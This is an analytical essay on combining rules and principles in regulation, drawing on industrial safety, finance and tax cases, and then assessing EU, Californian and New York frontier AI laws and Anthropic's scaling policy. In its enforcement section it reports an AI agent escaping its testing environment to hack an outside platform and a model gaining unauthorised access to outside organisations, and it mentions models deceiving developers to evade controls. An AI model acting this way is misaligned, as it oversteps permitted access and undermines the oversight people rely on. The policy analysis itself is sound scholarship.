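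The March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows how leaving a safety decision to managers' judgement can be dangerous. It killed 15 people in and around temporary trailers. BP's procedures called for a special assessment before anyone put a trailer within 350 feet of a processing unit, but managers could still decide that a closer site was acceptable, and these trailers were much closer. The managers were weighing an unlikely explosion against the daily convenience of having contractors near their work. A fixed minimum distance would have spared them that judgement, though some contractors would have had to walk further.

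Specific rules still leave gaps, and Hopkins would keep a general duty behind them. In 2009 the American workplace regulator proposed fining BP a further $87 million, partly because old relief valves at Texas City did not meet an industry standard. According to Hopkins, BP replied that the standard was only a recommendation and that most American refineries also had old valves that did not meet it. Under the British duty, the issue would have been whether BP could reasonably have done more. British courts consider industry practice but don't treat it as conclusive, so a company whose whole industry is careless has less protection than the FSA's lawyers expected RBS to have.

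Defenders of goal-setting can argue that operators should write the rules themselves, because they know their equipment and can change a limit without waiting years for new legislation. These rules can still be binding, since HSE can enforce the standards an operator promises to follow in its safety case. In practice, operators often promise to follow detailed industry standards, so much of the regime already works this way.

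The reply is sound but incomplete. BP wrote its own procedure for trailers, and some North Sea operators wrote performance standards too vague to test. An operator under pressure to keep producing has a reason to set a generous limit, or to let a manager waive a strict one during a busy week. HSE can object to the generous limit when it assesses the safety case, if its specialists know enough to recognise it. Inspectors can catch the waiver only by visiting the installation and comparing what people do with the commitments in the safety case.

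## How can rules and principles be combined?

Black thinks regulators should design rulebooks in tiers. Principles need detailed rules beneath them in some areas, and detailed rules need principles above them so that firms can't exploit the gaps. For example, a British offshore operator has a broad legal duty, and when it promises in its safety case to test a valve every month, it in effect writes itself a rule under that duty. Whoever writes the rulebook still has to decide which tier takes precedence when the two conflict, and what a firm must prove if it departs from the detailed rules.

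### Braithwaite's theory of legal certainty

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on regulating frontier AI, takes the usual view that specific rules give firms more certainty than principles do. John Braithwaite, co-author of the nursing-home study, argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that this depends on the conduct being regulated. He thinks rules tend to be more certain when the conduct is simple, stable and doesn't involve huge sums, but principles tend to be more certain when it is complex, changing and worth a lot of money. In his view, binding principles backed by non-binding rules are more certain still, especially if regulators, firms and others discuss the principles until they reach a shared understanding.

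In *Making tax law more certain*, Braithwaite (2003) proposes a way to combine rules and principles in tax law. The legislature would first enact binding principles, including a general one against tax avoidance. It would then write rules for the area, along with perhaps a dozen further sets of rules for the most common kinds of transaction, and explain how each of these sets serves the principles. If a rule conflicted with a principle, the principle would override it.

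In accounting, this scheme would keep the 75% test for leases as a worked example. A company that leased a machine for fourteen years of the machine's twenty-year useful life could no longer leave the debt off its balance sheet just by staying under 75%, because the binding question would be whether it had in substance bought the machine on credit.

### How well do the premises hold?

The claim about simple conduct is the easiest to accept, since it is easy to tell whether a pilot is over sixty. But even simple rules can come with unwritten ones. Braithwaite and Braithwaite give the example of a speed limit of 60 where the police ignore speeds up to about 65. Raban, in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, goes further and denies that bright-line rules provide more certainty at all. That seems too strong for ages and speeds, because even the unwritten rule is a number.

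For complex conduct, the theory holds only if extra rules eventually make the law less certain. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, agrees that added complexity has this effect past a certain point. One reason is that each new rule can conflict with any existing one. Australia's 31 nursing-home standards form 465 pairs, while a thousand American requirements form almost 500,000. At a hypothetical rate of one conflict per thousand pairs, the Australian list would probably contain none and the American list about 500.

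Australian inspectors agreed more often than American ones, but the two countries differed in many other ways. An early Wisconsin study described by Braithwaite and Braithwaite removes some of those differences. Five pairs of nursing-home professionals rated nine homes on only 11 criteria, and their ratings had an average reliability coefficient of 0.78. So Americans could agree reasonably well about American homes when the list was short. But these raters were working on a research project and did not have a thousand other requirements to check.

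The premise about money is less convincing. A firm with a lot at stake can pay advisers to find gaps between rules, but it can also pay lawyers to argue about what a principle means. The theory holds only if the second tactic works less well than the first. The lease experiments by Agoglia and colleagues give this some support, because finance chiefs agreed with one another more often under the less precise standard. The Orion case suggests the opposite, because even the High Court didn't say how the trustee should treat the two groups of investors.

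Braithwaite's preferred arrangement, with binding principles above non-binding rules, has the weakest support. The nursing-home study compared a short list with a long one, so it did not test this arrangement. English building law had roughly this arrangement before the Grenfell fire, and people in the industry still disagreed about what the guidance required. The arrangement could also leave honest taxpayers less certain, because they might follow a published example and still lose under the principle.

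Judges may also go back to treating the rules as binding, and Braithwaite's tax paper discusses what to do if that happens. Black saw early signs of something similar in British finance. The tribunal that heard appeals against the FSA seemed likely to demand a good deal of precision about what the FSA had told firms to do, even where no detailed rule existed.

There is better evidence that discussion helps. Researchers asked 410 Australian directors of nursing to rate their own nursing homes soon after an inspection, and on average the directors gave the same rating as the inspectors 92% of the time. Yet Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors in different states applied the same 31 standards quite differently. If so, the agreement came largely from people having trained and worked together. The Braithwaites also say Australia achieved this consensus in one small area "for a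 very short period of history".

People can also share an understanding that is wrong. The FSA and RBS, for example, largely agreed that the bank's risks were under control. Braithwaite's theory is about certainty, and a law can be perfectly certain without preventing harm. A law can also prevent harm because it is crude. Banking is complex, changing and involves large sums of money, yet Canada's simple limit on total borrowing may have helped to protect its banks. Braithwaite himself writes in *Thinking Dialectically About Complexity*, a chapter of his 2024 book, that there is "compelling evidence" for some simple bright-line rules for dealing with complexity.

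### What must a firm prove when it departs from the detail?

Lawmakers and regulators have combined rules and principles in several ways, which differ mainly in how they treat a firm that uses its own approach instead of following the rules.

| Device | Who has to prove what | Failure it reduces | Failure it may worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules under an overriding principle | The regulator can win against a firm that kept every rule, if it proves a breach of the principle | Evasion | Defensive compliance |
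| Approved code of practice | A firm that departed from the code must prove that it met the duty another way | Evasion | Box-ticking |
| Confirmed guidance | The regulator must prove a breach of the principle, and departing from the guidance doesn't count as one | Defensive compliance | Box-ticking |
| Safe harbour | A firm need only prove that it stayed inside; outside, the ordinary duty applies | Defensive compliance | Minimal effort |
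| Comply-or-explain code | A firm must publish its reasons for departing, and investors judge them | Box-ticking | Evasion through empty explanations |

Britain's general anti-abuse rule for tax, which dates from 2013, is an overriding principle of the kind in the top row. It lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of a scheme that complies with every detailed provision. The authority has to show that the scheme "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This strict test protects people who claim a relief that Parliament meant them to have. A looser test would catch more avoidance but also worry more honest taxpayers. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* calls such principles "notoriously difficult to apply" in countries whose tax law consists of detailed rules, although the tax system arguably can't do without them.

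Approved codes of practice under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put more of the burden on the firm. Breaking a code is not itself an offence. But if prosecutors show that a firm did not follow a relevant part of one, the court will treat the point as proved unless the firm shows that it complied with the law in some other way. For example, an offshore operator with fewer lifeboat places than the code's 150% would need evidence that its crew could escape just as well. This changes the law less than it seems to, because the Act already makes defendants prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

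A code like this makes evasion harder, since a firm can't simply say the duty is vague, but it also discourages better methods. Suppose an operator has a cheaper method that it believes is equally safe, but sees a 10% chance of failing to convince a court and paying £20 million. Its expected penalty is £2 million, so it will follow the code unless its own method would save more. If prosecutors had to prove that the method was inadequate and the risk fell to 4%, the method would need to save only £0.8 million. These figures are invented, but they show why the burden of proof matters even if few cases reach court. The EU's code of practice for AI developers raises the same question of who must prove what when a firm doesn't follow it.

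The FSA's confirmed guidance was supposed to avoid this pressure, since the FSA had promised not to use it as a "sword" against firms. But the "shield" it gave firms protected them only from the FSA. A court or the Financial Ombudsman could still side with a customer, so a nervous firm had reason to keep extra records even while following the guidance. The FSA also had to read each trade association's draft critically, because an industry that writes its own guidance will be tempted to make it undemanding.

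A safe harbour is stronger because the law treats the stated conduct as compliance. American health privacy rules offer one to hospitals that want to share patients' data without identifying them. A hospital can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small, or it can use the safe harbour and remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers. The list is much easier to apply, but it can fall behind as people find new ways to identify patients from the remaining data. The rules partly guard against this by denying the safe harbour to a hospital that actually knows the remaining data could identify someone.

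The invented firm with a duty to "take reasonable care" illustrates both the attraction and the danger of safe harbours. The regulator wanted it to spend £5 million, but it spent £7 million under a heavy penalty and £4 million under a light one. If the law treats spending £5 million as compliance, spending that amount becomes the firm's cheapest choice under either penalty. A safe harbour of this kind doesn't require anyone to judge the firm's motives, unlike Schwarcz's good-faith protection.

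But if the hazard needs £7 million of care, the safe harbour has removed the heavily penalised firm's reason to spend that much. A more demanding safe harbour doesn't fully solve this. If the law set it at £6 million, the firm facing a £2 million penalty would ignore it and spend £4 million, because its expected total cost would be £5.4 million, which is less than the cost of complying. Safe harbours therefore work best where the regulator knows roughly how much care is enough.

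Under a comply-or-explain code, a company either follows each provision or explains why it hasn't, and investors judge the explanation. Britain has used such codes for company boards since the early 1990s. In 2008 the retailer Marks & Spencer let Stuart Rose serve as both chairman and chief executive, although the code advised against combining the jobs. The company explained its reasons, some large shareholders objected publicly, and Rose kept both roles. This approach lets a company keep an unusual but sensible arrangement, and nobody has to prove a breach.

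A comply-or-explain code works only if someone reads the explanations and can act on them. Otherwise, a company can publish a stock explanation and carry on. If investors treat every departure as a fault, companies will comply just to avoid the argument, and the code will become a checklist. The approach also suits corporate governance better than industrial safety, because shareholders bear much of the harm from a bad board but little of the harm from an explosion that kills people living nearby.

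### Responsive enforcement

Firms' behaviour under any of these devices also depends on how the regulator reacts to a mistake. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose that inspectors begin with persuasion. If the firm doesn't improve, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Once the firm fixes the problem, the regulator returns to gentler treatment. Ayres and Braithwaite draw this as a pyramid because they expect regulators to settle most cases at the bottom. Persuasion is more effective when firms know that the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

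Responsive enforcement offers a way out of the enforcement paradox that Black describes. A firm that honestly misreads a principle has to correct its conduct but doesn't face a ruinous fine, so it has less need to over-comply or build a defensive file. The regulator also learns about the firm from how it responds to a warning, which is harder to fake than a statement of good intentions.

A selfish firm could still exploit the gentle start. Suppose it should spend £5 million a year on care but spends £4 million, and the first adverse inspection leads only to an instruction to spend the full amount in future. The firm gains at most £1 million by waiting for inspectors if they come every year, but can gain £10 million if they come once in ten years. Responsive enforcement therefore needs repeated contact, and Braithwaite and Hong (2015) call the lack of it an "iteration deficit". Where the first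 failure could kill many people, inspectors also have to escalate over poor precautions rather than wait for harm.

The most serious objection to this approach is that it requires strong political backing and a well-staffed, expert regulator of the kind Ford called for after the financial crisis. Expertise matters because an inspector has to tell a reasonable reading of a principle from one that merely suits the firm. The FSA's "regulatory dividend", which RBS received twice, was a kind of responsive treatment.

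A regulator needs backing because firms have to believe that it will escalate. Black notes that until shortly before 2008, prosecution in the magistrates' courts was often the only way to impose a formal sanction in British health and safety and environmental regulation. A regulator with few options between advice and prosecution can't raise the pressure gradually. When politicians complain about heavy-handed supervision, firms are also less likely to believe that the regulator will use the upper levels of the pyramid.

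Frequent friendly contact can also make inspectors too sympathetic to firms. Ayres and Braithwaite propose countering this by giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information and a part in the process. That would be difficult under Britain's offshore regime, where outsiders can't read a whole safety case.

Detailed rules still require capable regulators, as the American offshore agency showed before Deepwater Horizon, but a few well-chosen rules can reduce the demands on regulators. An inspector with modest training can count lifeboat places, which leaves specialists more time to question an operator about hazards that no rule describes.

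## How specific are the laws on frontier AI?

The frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York define precisely which companies they cover, and the two American laws set deadlines for reporting accidents. None of them specifies how safe a model must be. The EU leaves that to principles, while the two states mostly require large developers to write their own safety commitments and then follow them.

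The table sorts the main duties as of December 2026. "Self-written" means that the company chooses the content of the duty. The computing thresholds are measured in arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Bright line with an exception: above 10²⁵ operations, plus any the Commission designates | Bright line: above 10²⁶ operations | Bright line: above 10²⁶ operations |
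| Companies with the fullest duties | All providers of such models | Bright line: revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Bright line: revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Assessing and reducing severe risks | Principle | Self-written | Self-written |
| Cybersecurity | Principle: "adequate" protection | Self-written | Self-written |
| Reporting incidents | Principle: "without undue delay" | Bright line: 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Bright line: 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
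| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The EU's four duties

The AI Act applies these duties only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and that the European Commission can designate other models. A developer that stays just below the threshold could therefore still be subject to these duties.

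The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the text of the duties. A provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity

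All four duties depend on judgement. The reference to the state of the art lets the first duty become stricter as testing improves, without anyone amending the Act. But this works only if experts agree on what good testing is. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, thought it was too early to write particular tests into law because no agreed set existed. They suggested that developers first report the tests they were running, so that regulators could later turn the useful ones into requirements.

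### What signing the code of practice does

Independent experts wrote a code of practice for the Commission, published in July 2025, that describes the duties in more detail. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework for managing systemic risk, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and reports on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties. The chapter is more exact about when to report an accident. It replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

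The European Commission's list of signatories has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Article 55 lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official European technical standard. Following that standard will give a company a legal presumption of compliance, but the article attaches no such presumption to the code, so signing the code does not give a company a safe harbour. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". This resembles Britain's approved codes for workplace safety, under which a company that uses a different method has to justify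 it.

Signing also has less formal benefits. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions "increased trust". Rewarding signatories makes sense if they also behave better. But the FSA rewarded RBS for cooperation in much the same way, and signing is weak evidence of good conduct because it takes little effort.

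### The first enforcement test

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

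Two accidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

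Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission was still gathering information at that point. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

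The Commission may find that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think a research exemption excludes testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, but Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from development. One way to reconcile the two is to read the Act as requiring a provider to manage development risks for models it goes on to sell, but this would still leave out a model that a company tests and never releases.

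That is a gap in coverage, like those Ford blamed for much of the financial crisis, so neither more precise nor broader safety duties would close it.

### Thresholds and deadlines in California and New York

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then rewrote it to follow California's law closely. The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

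Toner and Fist had warned that a computing threshold would tempt companies into creative accounting. They compared it to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which leads some customers to split large payments into smaller ones. Both states guard against the simplest version of this by counting later training toward the threshold. A company that uses 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations to train a base model and another 0.4 × 10²⁶ to fine-tune it has used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total, which exceeds the threshold.

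The threshold still misses models that become dangerous with less computing power, and neither state can designate such models as the Commission can. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

The revenue test also exempts some developers of very capable models from penalties. A start-up with such a model and few customers must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but both laws penalize only large developers for breaking these duties.

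The reporting deadlines seem to be the firmest part of the two laws. New York gives a company 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", starting when the company determines that one has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The company therefore can't postpone the deadline by putting off its conclusion. California gives a company 15 days from when it discovers the incident.

But the definition of an incident is narrow and partly vague. Most categories require that someone was hurt or that a "catastrophic risk" came true. Both laws define this as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a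 test designed to provoke it.

If nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, California's 15-day deadline applied only if the agent's behaviour fell into that last category. To decide that, the company would have had to judge how much the episode revealed about a disaster that hadn't happened. It is easy to check whether a company reported within 15 days, but harder to determine whether the deadline applied in this case.

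The states do better than the EU on models that companies keep in-house. A large developer has to explain how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

The central duty in both state laws is to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

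Neither law requires any particular answer. Both legislatures declared in their statements of intent that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but neither made this a duty. Brookings presents California's approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation, much as Toner and Fist had suggested.

This gives a company a reason to promise little. Suppose it can promise either 30 days of independent testing before each release or "appropriate external testing". Later, a rival is about to launch, and skipping the tests would be worth $50 million. (Both figures are invented.) A $1 million penalty is unlikely to make the company keep the exact promise, and under the vague one it might not owe even that. Neither law defines what counts as a single violation, so a court might count several, but it would need to count 50 before California's maximum penalty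 matched the gain.

A careful company has the same reason to be vague. If its testers finish on day 28 and find nothing wrong, releasing the model that day would break the exact promise, even though nobody would be less safe. Its lawyers will probably suggest the word "appropriate" instead. This is defensive compliance at the drafting stage, and it leaves the public knowing less about what the company plans to do.

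A company can also change its framework, but both laws require it to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The public justification is useful, as it is under a comply-or-explain code, but nobody has to accept it. A frontier developer in California doesn't need anyone's approval for its framework, whereas Britain's offshore operators, who also write many of their own commitments, need HSE to accept them.

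Someone also has to notice when a company breaks its promise. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft of the California bill required companies to describe their testing "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to pay independent auditors to check each year whether they had followed their own protocols. Legislators removed both requirements. New York's final law also does not require audits, and according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it lost its whistleblower protections. California kept protections for employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. These employees may be the most likely to report a breach.

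The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or bypassed their own safety promises in the past two years. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to a report in The Next Web that November.

This is good evidence that developers abandon commitments when they become inconvenient, but weaker evidence that the legal duty to follow them is the cause. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so much of the backsliding ARI describes may have happened while the commitments were voluntary. Competition also gives companies a reason to drop burdensome commitments, whether or not a court can enforce them. Comparing the wording of frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect would be a better test. Publication also gives developers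 a reason to keep their frameworks substantive, since employees and customers can read them and see if they are empty.

The EU's position is a little stronger. A signatory of the code also writes its own framework, but the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk still applies, so the Commission can object that a promise was too weak even if the company kept it. But the Commission needs to know what the company did. The open letter to EU leaders complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Even the bright-line threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only as reliable as the company's count unless someone can verify it.

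### Britain and the American federal proposals

Britain relies mainly on its existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and asked regulators to apply them in their own fields, at first without a legal duty. This works reasonably well when a bank's chatbot misleads a customer, because the FCA can use the Consumer Duty. It works less well for the company that trained the underlying model, because the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon doesn't clearly fall within the remit of a financial or broadcasting regulator. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

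Congress could pre-empt state laws on AI, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. ARI wants any pre-emption to be narrow and to come only after Congress passes a strong federal framework.

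The federal government has already acted without such a law. According to ARI, the government effectively limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked for a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A developer facing it has no rule to check and no stated principle to interpret, so its interpretive risk is about as high as it could be.

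ARI proposes "a rules-based approach to controlling AI deployment", with a clearly defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting a model. It also wants the government to have the final say on safety standards, because companies that benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them. The government could act if a developer violated clear standards, or if a model posed "substantial risks to public safety". The second test is a principle, so the proposal is less rules-based than its label suggests. Its rules would mainly govern how officials reach a decision, which is still an improvement on an unexplained request from the White House.

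Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the bill's maximum civil penalty as $250,000 per violation per day. A five-day violation could therefore bring a larger penalty than California's maximum for a single violation.

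Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different mixture in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training.

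The risk assessments are open duties, and their value would depend on the evaluators. The wait is closer to a bright line, because it would apply even if the company and the government were both convinced that a model was safe. Canada's borrowing limit worked the same way for its banks. But someone would still have to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last. A company could avoid the wait by releasing several modest improvements instead of one large one, unless the law measured them together, as the states do with computing.

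David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase usually means that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage. The charge has some merit, because a rich company can pay for evaluators and survive a 90-day delay more easily than a smaller rival, and a delay that applies to every company protects the one in the lead. Toner and Fist had also named capture by powerful incumbents as a risk, and Toner was on the board of OpenAI's non-profit at the time.

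Sacks's objection is stronger against the wait than against some other parts of the plan. A government power to block training would constrain Anthropic too, and a revenue threshold like California's could spare small companies the cost of evaluators. Applying the wait only to the largest developers would let their rivals catch up, but it would also leave a small company free to use a dangerous model at once.

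## Which mix suits frontier AI hazards that are poorly understood?

Schuett and colleagues would start as the EU's AI Act does, mainly with principles, such as a duty to reduce a system's risks to an acceptable level. But they want regulators and independent experts to watch closely how developers meet that duty, and governments to urgently build the expertise this requires. More of the principles would become rules as good practice emerged. California and New York have so far given developers the freedom in this proposal, but not much of the oversight.

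### How specific should each requirement be?

Schuett and colleagues would decide separately for each requirement how specific it should be and who should supply the detail. A precise rule makes sense if experts understand the risk and know what conduct would reduce it. The case for one is stronger if companies badly need legal certainty or have strong reasons to cut corners. The detail could come from the legislature, the regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards, depending on who has the knowledge, who can update the text quickly, whose interests match the public's, and whether anyone can overrule them.

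They applied these questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper of 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that ties safety measures to a model's capabilities | Low | Companies, with regulators overseeing them |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Low | Companies |
| Reporting on models and sharing information | High | Regulators |
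| Security, including protection against theft of a model | Medium | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | High for ordinary software flaws, lower for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators and standards bodies, with companies' help on AI flaws |
| Marking AI-generated material | Fairly high | Standards bodies, with companies' help |
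| Research on risks | Low | Government institutes for priorities, researchers and companies for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Low | Standards bodies for objectives, companies for methods |
| Controls on training data | Low | Mostly companies |

Reporting rules can already be specific because a regulator can know what it wants a company to report without knowing how to make the model safe. Testing rules are much harder to specify because test results depend on elicitation, which means giving a model tools, better instructions or extra training to bring out everything it can do. An elicitation method that works on one model may miss the abilities of another, and the company's own staff usually know best which method to use.

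Schuett and colleagues call their framework "a rather coarse tool" and are unsure about many of these placements. A bigger problem is that its questions can give conflicting answers, and the framework has no way to weigh them. If a hazard is poorly understood and the company would profit from ignoring it, the lack of understanding favours a principle, but the profit motive may favour a rule. Schuett and colleagues accept that bad incentives could point either way, since a company that would exploit a vague duty might also game a precise one. They rely on close oversight to deal with this, so their case for principles depends on how good that oversight is.

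They also acknowledge that American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements and becoming more principles-based from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents. Their explanation is that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, because the American military had developed the technology, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

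### Do the assumptions behind this proposal hold?

The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say that more rules might be better if some of them are wrong:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have little expertise or information.
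- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and promised specific safeguards for models that reached them. Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no such promise.

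Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

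This strongly supports the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and that testing is immature. But some safeguards have matured. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used filters to screen prompts to its relevant models and their answers for dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies have introduced similar filters. A regulator could now require such filters for any model that passes the quick tests, even though nobody knows exactly how dangerous the model would be without them. Schuett and colleagues' 2024 advice to keep requirements on misuse abstract is therefore already a little out of date.

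Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to build better filters. This supports the assumption that developers can improve safety practices, but Anthropic did so because it had to meet a fairly definite requirement before launching a product. The assumption only partly holds for security. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

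### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

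Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another problem that Anthropic saw in its old policy. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any law that lets a developer decide whether its own model has crossed such a threshold would create the same incentive.

The promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 keeps the existing safeguards but presents many of the stronger safeguards as industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. In return, the company promises to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that covers some models used only internally.

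Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework", because outside review of its reports is required only in narrow circumstances. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

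The episode confirms that incentives can lead a developer to retreat from its own safety policy, even at Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind. It is much weaker evidence against binding rules, because a law that imposed the same safeguards on Anthropic's competitors would remove much of its reason to retreat, although the law would not bind companies abroad.

By 26 May 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. No legislature could keep up with that pace, which is a good argument for leaving detail out of statutes. But a company that can revise its own safety rules every month could also use that freedom to weaken them.

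### Is it easier to judge safety than to specify it?

The weakest assumption seems to be that regulators can judge practices more easily than they can write rules. People can often find a hole in an argument they couldn't have written, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of its own models had passed its thresholds, even with full access to those models and its staff. A regulator with less information is unlikely to do better.

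Under the proposal, regulators would have to make such judgements, because Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier model. A developer could argue, for instance, that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Anthropic's test results would make that argument hard to sustain, so the case would have to show that filters, monitoring and protection against theft are good enough. British offshore operators also have to justify their safeguards, but they can draw on long experience with valves and pipes. The forum essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that there is no agreed measure of an AI model's safety.

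When the evidence is ambiguous, the side with the burden of proof loses. If the developer must show that the model is safe enough, an inconclusive laboratory trial means it can't release the model without stronger safeguards, but if the regulator must show that the model is dangerous, the same trial lets the developer go ahead. For poorly understood hazards, who bears this burden may matter more than how precisely the duty is worded.

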